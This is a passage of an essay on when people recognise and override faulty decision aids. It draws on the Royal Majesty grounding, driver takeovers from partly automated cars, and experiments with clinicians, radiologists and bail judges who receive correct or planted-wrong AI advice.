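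The buoys also failed as an independent check. The captain asked about them repeatedly, which was sensible because a buoy does not depend on the GPS. But glare from the setting sun prevented the chief officer from seeing the first one, so he identified it from the GPS position, and he didn't tell the captain this. The second officer said he had seen the next one when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it.

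### Deciding to check

The second officer's explanation was plausible if he considered only the missing buoy. Suppose a position error this large occurs on one watch in 10,000. Suppose also that on a ship in the correct lane, lookouts would report strange red lights one time in 100, an officer would miss the buoy one time in 50, and lookouts would report blue and white water ahead one time in 100. On a ship 17 miles to the west, all three are almost certain.

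These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence adds up if the three events are independent. After the red lights, the chance that the ship is badly off course is about 1%. It rises to 33% when the buoy fails to appear and to 98% when the lookouts report the water. An officer who finds an innocent explanation for each event, and then forgets the event, will never put the chance above a few per cent.

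He also didn't need to be 98% sure, or even 33%, to check the ship's position. A quick check requires very little evidence that an aid is wrong, far less than overriding it does. The Loran-C receiver in the chart room could have given him an independent position almost at once, or he could have switched the radar from its 6-mile range to its 12-mile range, which would have shown Nantucket. With $7 million at stake, a 1% chance of being off course carries an expected cost of about $70,000, which easily justifies a minute's work.

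By the time the officers acted, they had no time left to work out what to do. At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply to one side and then the other, and the second officer immediately switched to manual steering. This gave him control of the ship, but he still didn't know where it was. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He confirmed the position in the chart room and ordered the helmsman to turn hard right, but the ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. If the depth alarm had been at its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have given them up to 40 minutes' warning.

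One accident can show how each safeguard failed, but not how often such safeguards fail. Investigators also know which lights mattered, whereas the second officer had to pick them out from everything else that happened on his watch. The NTSB blamed the design of the equipment, the lack of training and the cruise line's procedures as well as the officers. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a similar fallback to dead reckoning on a passenger ferry, whose electronic chart continued to estimate its position after it lost its GPS signal in coastal waters. Several alarms were sounding, but they coincided with a change of watch at two in the morning.

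### Drivers and the limits of their cars

Drivers often take back control from partly automated cars, so these cars provide many more cases to study than a single shipwreck does. In a *Level 2* car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for safety. A *Level 3* car drives itself under stated conditions, and the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over.

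*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a pair of driver studies, distinguishes system limits from system failures. At a limit, the car prompts the driver to take over and then switches its automation off. In a failure, the car responds wrongly and gives no warning, while the display still shows the system as active. A limit listed in the manual can still look like a failure to the driver if the car does not detect the limit. The Royal Majesty's console had the same defect, since its display looked no different after the ship lost its GPS signal.

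A car is most likely to give no warning when it fails to detect the hazard. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, some systems failed to detect stationary, irregularly shaped obstacles, so they neither slowed down nor gave the driver an effective warning. The driver then has to see the obstacle herself and realise that the car has not detected it.

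Wang and Zhou (2026) collected the largest set of recorded takeovers among recent studies in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, with 16,446 occasions on which 364 people resumed control from Level 2 systems on ordinary roads. They excluded unclear cases and planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers that occurred while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

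In some of the excluded cases, selective override works. If a car's system cannot stop at red lights, a driver who brakes for one is overriding it in a known failure regime. A red light is an excellent cue because it is conspicuous and unambiguous, and drivers are already used to looking for it. Failures are harder to recognise when following another car, because the system usually handles this correctly and the driver has to notice when it doesn't.

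Wang and Zhou studied what prompts drivers to take over, using looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. If a car approaches another at 5 metres per second, looming is 0.1 per second at a gap of 50 metres and 0.25 per second at 20 metres. They fitted a model of how people brake to 822 cases in which drivers had just taken over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from various moments when the system was in control. Drivers were more likely to take over when the actual looming was greater than the model predicted.

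This is only an association, but it suggests that drivers notice when the car lets a gap close faster than they would themselves. If so, they can compare the car's driving with their own and don't have to remember a list of its limits. A doctor can't check a kidney estimate this way, because she has never calculated filtration rates by eye. Drivers might also lose this ability if they rarely drove without assistance, though Wang and Zhou did not test this.

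In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system switched off. In many cars, pressing the brake both cancels the automation and starts slowing the car. The second officer on the Royal Majesty had to cancel the automation and begin steering manually as separate steps, and manual steering was of little use to him until he knew where to go.

Drivers may still act late. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the *time to collision*, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched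 off. Some of this is unavoidable, because a car takes time to slow down and the researchers had selected cases in which the gap was still shrinking. Even so, a driver who believes she has taken over just in time may have less margin than she thinks.

The data contain only takeovers that happened, so they can't give a hit rate. A hit rate would also require a count of the times a car reached its limit and the driver did nothing, including the times when no harm resulted.

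### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

A driver who spots a stationary obstacle doesn't immediately know whether the car has detected it. She can brake at once or wait to see what the car does. Suppose she is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and sees the obstacle from 150 metres away. The deceleration needed to stop in time is v²/2d, where v is her speed and d is the remaining distance.

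| Time spent waiting | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 150 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 94 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 67 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 39 m | 9.9 m/s² |

The last figure is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road, and the table doesn't include the time the driver needs to move her foot. She can be almost certain that the car has failed to detect the obstacle only when it is nearly too late. However, she loses very little by braking early if the car would have stopped anyway. Under the gain formula, a high false-alarm rate is acceptable when each false alarm does little harm, so drivers should intervene on weak evidence. A doctor who rejects a sound recommendation may do real harm, so she needs stronger evidence than a driver does.

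Drivers can intervene early only if they are watching, and a reliable system gives them less reason to watch. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) studied 14 people during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds inattentive drivers to pay attention. If they ignore the reminders, it eventually slows the car and locks them out of Autopilot. The drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found periods when they could ignore the road without consequences from the system. Fourteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern resembles the one on the Royal Majesty, where people also came to respond to an alarm that was meant as a backup to their own attention.

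Drivers can also become worse at the task they take back from automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people avoided obstacles either while steering manually or just after taking over from automatic steering. Those who had just taken over swerved further from their path and had less time to spare before a collision. They had looked further ahead while the car was steering, so inattention is not an obvious explanation. The later paper suggests that the link between looking and steering weakens when people stop using it. The effect appeared within a single drive, so it doesn't show how much skill people lose over months or years.

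### How long it takes to regain control

Even when a system alerts the operator at its limit, the operator needs time to respond. After a takeover request in a Level 3 car, the driver has to stop what she is doing, look at the road, work out why the car issued the request, and get her hands and feet back on the controls. In a simulator experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car issued its request seven seconds before it would reach a collision on the road ahead, and participants had to abandon a memory task at once. A car moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 194 metres in seven seconds.

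Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton in which people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. With a range this wide, the average is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. If the average driver needs four seconds and one in twenty needs ten, a seven-second warning is well above the average but too short for those slower drivers. The slowest people in the study would not necessarily have crashed with seven seconds' warning, since people hurry when they see danger.

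When the end of the stated conditions is predictable, designers can give drivers far more time to take over. *When there is no rush to take over* tested 32 people in a simulator as their car approached a motorway exit, where they would have to drive themselves. Because the exit was known well in advance, the car could inform the driver, then warn her, then tell her to take over, a sequence that an obstacle in the road usually doesn't allow.

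Without an alert, the driver's time to respond starts when the cue becomes visible, and she loses some of it before she notices the cue. If an obstacle comes into view seven seconds ahead and she looks up after three, she has four seconds left to understand the situation and act. Additional knowledge of the car's limits can help her only with understanding, and only if she can recall it instantly.

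### Showing the situation before the advice

If operators miss cues because the aid directs their attention elsewhere, a designer could show them the circumstances of the case before the recommendation. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, using an imaginary mission to Mars. An "AI Mission Computer" advised participants as they decided whether to land a probe or call off the landing.

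One group of participants first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A second group saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each, and a third group saw no screens. Everyone then examined six charts of the planned descent and made a provisional decision before seeing the computer's advice and making a final decision. They had no time limit.

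The experiment had two phases with 90 people in each, and each person judged ten landings. In the first phase the computer was always right. Before they saw its advice, people who had seen the situation agreed with it more often than those who hadn't. Once they had seen the advice, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the advice made up for what the uninformed group didn't know.

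In the second phase the computer was right only 60% of the time, and it failed under certain weather conditions that participants had not been told about. Those who had seen the situation were significantly less likely to accept its wrong advice (p = 0.0006). Their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, while their agreement with correct advice rose towards 100%. If they had reached both figures, they would have been right on 84% of landings, compared with 60% from always following the computer.

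In Srivastava and colleagues' study, the screens clearly helped when the computer's advice was wrong. There was no significant effect on overall agreement with the computer, but overall agreement, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether the recommendations people rejected were wrong.

The screens may have taught participants that the computer was unreliable in certain weather, or simply made them better at judging landings themselves. The experiment can't separate these effects. The second would still be useful, because it would make operators more accurate inside the regime, but it would not show that they had recognised the regime. Committing to a provisional answer before the computer could sway them probably helped participants too, because they never had to argue themselves out of its advice.

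People who saw the extra screens reported more effort and mental demand. That was manageable on an imaginary spacecraft with no deadline, but it may not be in a cockpit, as *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) found with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once, and software could take over some of the work when it estimated that they had too much to do. In some sessions a "transparent" display showed what the automation was doing and why, and in others the display left this out.

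The transparent display significantly increased the aviators' workload and worsened both their monitoring of the system and their understanding of the situation. They kept a better grasp of events when they could choose when to hand over a task than when the software did so without their approval. The experiment didn't involve a known failure regime, so it can't show whether transparency would help people override the software. It does show that information about an aid can take up the attention an operator needs for the case itself.

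Srivastava and colleagues showed people the weather, which they needed for their own judgement anyway, whereas Vogl and colleagues showed them the workings of the automation, which they had to understand in addition to doing their own tasks. If a crowded screen has room for only one more item, a fact about the case that coincides with the aid's weakness is probably a better choice than information about how the aid works. On the Royal Majesty, the Loran-C position, shown beside the GPS position on the main console, would have been such a fact.

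A designer could also show this information only when it becomes relevant. Forsey-Smerek's *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems* tested cues that appeared when a change in the task or surroundings should affect how much people relied on the system. The 64 participants generally found the cues helpful but not essential, and cues that came too often seemed less useful. Problems in running the experiment prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues helped people rely on the system more appropriately.

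### Minutes and seconds

More time helps with some parts of recognition but not others. The Royal Majesty's officers had 33 hours and still missed the failure because nothing prompted them to check. A driver may have only a few seconds, but the vehicle ahead draws her attention as it grows larger in her windscreen. If she fails, it is more likely because she cannot brake in time.

Most clinical decisions with a known failure regime resemble the ship more than the car. A doctor adjusting a drug dose usually has several minutes and can often wait for another test. But nothing draws her attention to a man's wasted arms under a blanket, and a kidney estimate of 95 looks the same whether or not it is right. If she reads the estimate first, it may seem to settle the matter, as the GPS map did for the second officer. She is more likely to notice the wasting if she routinely looks at the patient's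 muscles before opening the result, because she then doesn't need to suspect the number first.

Checking for warning cues before every prescription is practical for one or two known weaknesses in the aid. A doctor who had to look for twenty cues each time would soon skip some, particularly if most had never revealed a problem. In an emergency, she may have time only to glance at the patient, not to wait for a better test. She can then override the estimate of kidney function only if she has already decided what to do instead, such as giving a first dose that is safe for patients with poor kidney function.

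## What tests with clinicians show

In most experiments on whether clinicians catch an aid's mistakes, researchers plant some wrong advice and count how often clinicians reject it. This count combines rejections of obviously wrong advice, such as an absurdly large dose, with rejections based on knowledge of a failure regime. A doctor uses that knowledge when she rejects a normal-looking dose because she knows the aid goes wrong with that kind of patient.

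### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses on a screen and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

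The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as coming from an AI. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. This warning gave the doctors a reason for caution without indicating which patients it applied to.

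Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which a doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The abstract compares this with the 29%, which is not a fair comparison because the 29% excludes such requests, and doctors made them after 36% of the safe recommendations. With those requests included, doctors stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations.

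The doctors were therefore 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe recommendation as a safe one. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so 59% of the stops were justified. If only one in twenty had been unsafe, the same doctors would have stopped 41 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and 275 of the 950 safe ones, and 13% of their stops would have been justified. Stopping safe recommendations may have done little harm, because the doctor then gives her own dose, which is probably safe too. The change is a loss only if the AI's dose was better than hers, but a hospital would buy such an aid because it expected the AI's doses to be better.

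Stopping a recommendation is also a crude measure of resisting it. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each doctor moved towards the AI as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.60, and settles on 0.28. Her influence score is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. She would stop the machine from giving 0.60, so she counts as having rejected its advice, but she now prescribes 40% more than she first chose. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, so some doctors probably moved towards doses they would have stopped a machine from giving.

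Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations. They also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised the mistake from the dose itself. After one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through.

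### Strange doses and misleading patients

Checking for implausible doses is useful because it requires no knowledge of the aid and can catch errors that nobody predicted. But it misses wrong advice that looks ordinary, such as the kidney estimate of 95 for the man with wasted muscles, and it leads doctors to reject good advice that looks strange. Festor and colleagues call the second problem a "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI that is better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend something they wouldn't have done, and if it gives no reason, they can't easily tell a good new idea from a mistake.

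Sepsis aids may also have failure regimes that a doctor could learn in advance. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss the AI Clinician, an experimental program that uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The electronic record omits some of the fluid that patients lose, so the program can recommend the wrong amount. It might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

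A good doctor might refuse the fluid without knowing anything about the program. If she knows that the program doesn't take swelling into account, she also has a reason to check for it before she reads the dose. The table shows when medical judgement and knowledge of the program's weakness lead to different decisions.

| | The recommended dose looks ordinary | The recommended dose looks extreme |
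|---|---|---|
| The patient is waterlogged | Only knowledge of the weakness counts against the advice | Both count against it |
| The patient is not waterlogged | Neither counts against it | The dose looks wrong but may be right |

All the unsafe recommendations in the simulation belong in the right-hand column because the researchers defined "unsafe" as an extreme dose. They acknowledge that this definition may have made the doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. Testing the second ability would require doses that look reasonable on the screen but are wrong for only a particular kind of patient.

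Habli and colleagues think that aids like this leave doctors with two bad choices. A doctor can work out her own answer every time, in which case the aid adds little, or accept its answer blindly. If she knows that the aid fails for swollen patients, she can avoid both by working out the fluid dose herself only for those patients.

### A bias tied to age

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues gave an AI this kind of weakness. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked. The 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary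 disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the AI's predictions were systematically biased in three of the six, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

The researchers trained the biased models to make a particular mistake, such as predicting a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray a model had relied on. For these older patients, a map might highlight areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia.

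Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The sound models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. Heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the biased predictions. On these figures, an aid without heat maps would lower overall accuracy if its bias affected more than about one case in five, since at that rate the loss (0.2 × 11.3) and the gain (0.8 × 2.9) are both about 2.3 points. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment on treating the same condition, also found that inaccurate predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

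This study does test whether clinicians can recognise a failure regime. A high pneumonia score for a woman of 82 looks like any other high score, so the clinicians could not rely on a sense that something was odd. But they had only three cases from which to work out that the model scored pneumonia too high in old people. To do so, they had to notice that the map highlighted bone, know that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and realise that thin bones are a sign of age. The player in the assembly-line game needed about 45 objects to learn a rule with two conditions, even though she saw the right answer after every one.

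The clinicians would not have needed all that reasoning if they had been told to ignore the pneumonia score in patients over 80. The experiment tested whether they could discover the failure regime themselves, which is much harder than using a rule they have been taught. The volunteers who rerouted flights with a printed card had such a rule and seemed to benefit from it, but they were not clinicians treating patients. Since every patient's record includes their age, a hospital that knew the rule could also have its software withhold the score for patients over 80, as with asthma.

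### Radiologists who could see the AI's doubts

An aid can warn operators that it is uncertain by displaying a probability close to 50%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how 227 professional radiologists used such probabilities. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the addition of the AI's probabilities for a list of diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an existing algorithm trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

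The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved towards it. Seeing the probabilities improved their accuracy when the AI was highly confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologist was unsure and hurt when the radiologist was confident.

These radiologists could see when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and they would have done better if they had ignored those predictions and relied on their own readings. They seem to have gone wrong in how they combined the AI's number with what they already believed.

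Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they double-counted information that both they and the AI had drawn from the image. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI also reports 31%, based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and concludes that the disease is probably present (64%).

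If she also underweights the AI, multiplying by two instead of four, she reaches 47%, so one mistake partly cancels the other. In the researchers' model, someone who only underweights the AI always gains from seeing its answer, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Someone who counts the same evidence twice can end up worse off than if she had never seen the answer.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. It contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had, so it could help radiologists see when the AI was missing something. But the researchers calculated that most patients would be best served by a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only a few by a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. That last group would be much larger if radiologists correctly combined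 the AI's answer with their own assessment.

### Wrong prompts on scans

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong suggestions can sway radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

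*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a smaller test with nine readers, who examined 20 brain scans once with an AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The table gives both sets of results by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | False aneurysms dismissed: without AI | False aneurysms dismissed: with AI |
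|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

"Dismissed" means the reader rated the scan as unremarkable. In the mammography study, every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. The aneurysm study includes a comparison without suggestions, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

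The wrong mammogram suggestions tested how people respond to bad advice in general, while the aneurysm errors are closer to a failure regime. Examples in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* include an infundibulum, which is a widening where a small artery branches off, and an artery that splits briefly into two channels. A hospital could warn readers that the AI mistakes these harmless variants for aneurysms. But a reader who can tell that a bulge is an infundibulum has already made the diagnosis. The warning might remind her to consider an infundibulum, but it would do little for a beginner who can't tell one from an aneurysm.

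People may also respond to wrong advice without thinking much about its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy under either label. If participants had been thinking about the typical weaknesses of machines, one might expect the label to have made a difference.

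### Doctors and language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer and cite sources, which gives a doctor more to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question about skin disease. In the test, CORA used Llama 4 Scout, an openly available language model. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then answered again. None of CORA's mistakes were planted.

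The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. They would have done better by always following CORA, a comparison the paper does not make but its counts allow. CORA was right in 171 of the cases the physicians had got wrong and wrong in 48 of those they had got right, so it was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%.

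Physicians relied heavily on the sources. The next table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 121 | 50 |
| Physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 23 | 25 |
| Physician kept her own answer | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |

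The lack of a supporting source is a cue that CORA may be wrong. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a source that supported the answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. The physicians were right to be more cautious without support, and they resisted nearly all of the wrong answers in those cases, but they also turned down two-thirds of the right ones.

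In those 75 unsupported cases, following CORA every time would have produced 50 right answers, while the physicians' own choices produced 40. CORA was less reliable than usual there, but still more reliable than the physicians. In the gain formula, u1 was lower than a1, so recognising the regime was no reason to override. CORA's accuracy on similar questions rose to 93% when the researchers ran it with the more capable GPT-5, which would leave physicians even fewer mistakes to correct.

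The sources may not have caused all of these differences. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources generously. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reminder above every rating to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right. The most dangerous cases are still wrong answers that appear to have support. The physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases, and a rule to "check the sources" would not have stopped them.

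Other researchers have studied what happens when the model's advice is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study, radiology residents judged breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model, some of them misleading. For patients with cancer, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of residents early in their training. Advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did about as well with misleading estimates as with sound ones.

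Even when the model's estimate was sound, the early-stage residents gave the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers, although they chose the right next step for 92%. They may have followed the model because they had no firm opinion of their own to weigh against it.

### What experience adds

Experience can protect clinicians from an aid's mistakes by making them better at judging the case, or merely by making them less willing to follow the aid, since a clinician who ignores it altogether can't be misled by it. Studies can distinguish these explanations by testing how experienced clinicians respond when the aid's advice is correct.

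In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the beginners and did at least as well as them when the suggestion was right, so their extra resistance was selective. The aneurysm study is harder to interpret. The most experienced readers dismissed the same share of false findings with the AI as without it, which might mean that they checked each finding carefully or that they ignored the AI. To tell which, we would need to know whether they also missed real aneurysms that the AI had found.

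Some experienced clinicians have reasons to distrust aids in general. During the planning of *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a study of mammography, a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier computer detection systems. A radiologist who remembers an old system's constant false alarms may reject more of a new system's advice, whether or not it is sound. That would raise both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate.

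In the sepsis simulation, senior doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and junior doctors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. With those requests included, the juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%. Junior doctors who know when to ask for help can make up for much of their inexperience, provided that a senior doctor is available.

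Clinicians can have long experience with a disease and still not know where an aid fails. A physician who has treated pneumonia for thirty years may have no more reason than a new graduate to suspect that a model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80, until someone tells them. Experience matters more when clinicians have to find a cue that takes skill to see, such as an infundibulum, or decide what to do instead of following the aid. A first-year resident who knows that the aid is wrong about a mammogram still needs the skill to read it.

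### What the experiments leave out

In the studies with planted errors, clinicians saw far more bad advice than they would from an aid good enough to use in practice. Half of the AI predictions in the respiratory failure study were biased, a third of the sepsis recommendations were unsafe, and 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong. People who see frequent errors may become more suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the similar concern that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they report a cancer when a screening list contains an unusually high share of them. If an aid failed once a month on a ward, doctors would see long runs of good advice, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their GPS, and might reject fewer of the errors.

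The participants could usually concentrate on one case at a time. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient but set no deadline. They acknowledge that their simulation lacked the competing demands of a real unit. The lack of distraction probably matters most when a cue takes effort to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify.

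The simulation also removed some of the doctors' usual safeguards. In intensive care, doctors normally set a target for blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the drug until the patient reaches it. A poor first dose does less harm that way, because someone sees its effect and corrects it. In the simulation, each doctor made one decision about the next hour and moved on.

Written cases have a further problem when the cue can only be noticed by seeing the patient. A case about the man with wasted muscles would have to mention his thin arms, because doctors could not otherwise know about them, so it could not test whether they would notice his arms themselves. Mannequins are not much better, since it is hard to tell by looking at one whether the patient is meant to be overloaded with fluid. These tests can show whether doctors act on a fact they are given, but many real records omit that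 fact, and a busy doctor may never look for it.

Written cases also differ from consultations in that the doctor reads the facts before the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised test of an AI that listened to consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. An early suggestion can influence what she asks next. If the AI suggests a harmless chest infection in the second minute, she may never ask about asthma.

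## What happens when people may override as they see fit

Courts, welfare agencies and companies let people override decision aids every day, and some have records of how those decisions turned out. These people face the aid's own errors rather than planted ones, and they rarely get a list of its weaknesses, so they have to work out for themselves which recommendations to reject.

### Bail judges and a risk score

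Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether arrested people go home or stay in jail until trial. In the large US city they examined, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

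A judge might override the algorithm just because she is more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 83 with the lowest scores would have committed misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff will match it on this test.

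But some of those 83 were in jail because the judge had detained them, so nobody could observe what they would have done if free. The same problem arises when a doctor overrides the machine and does no biopsy. To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges more or less at random within a shift, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. For everyone with a score below some cut-off, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They then fitted a straight line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates the share of these defendants who would commit misconduct if all of them were released. Repeating this for other cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

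About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% figure is more certain. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants.

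The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. Since they released 83%, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among the people they detained. That estimate could easily be several points out, but it suggests that the judges were not reliably detaining the riskier defendants.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the less accurate judges weren't just pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime. They also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

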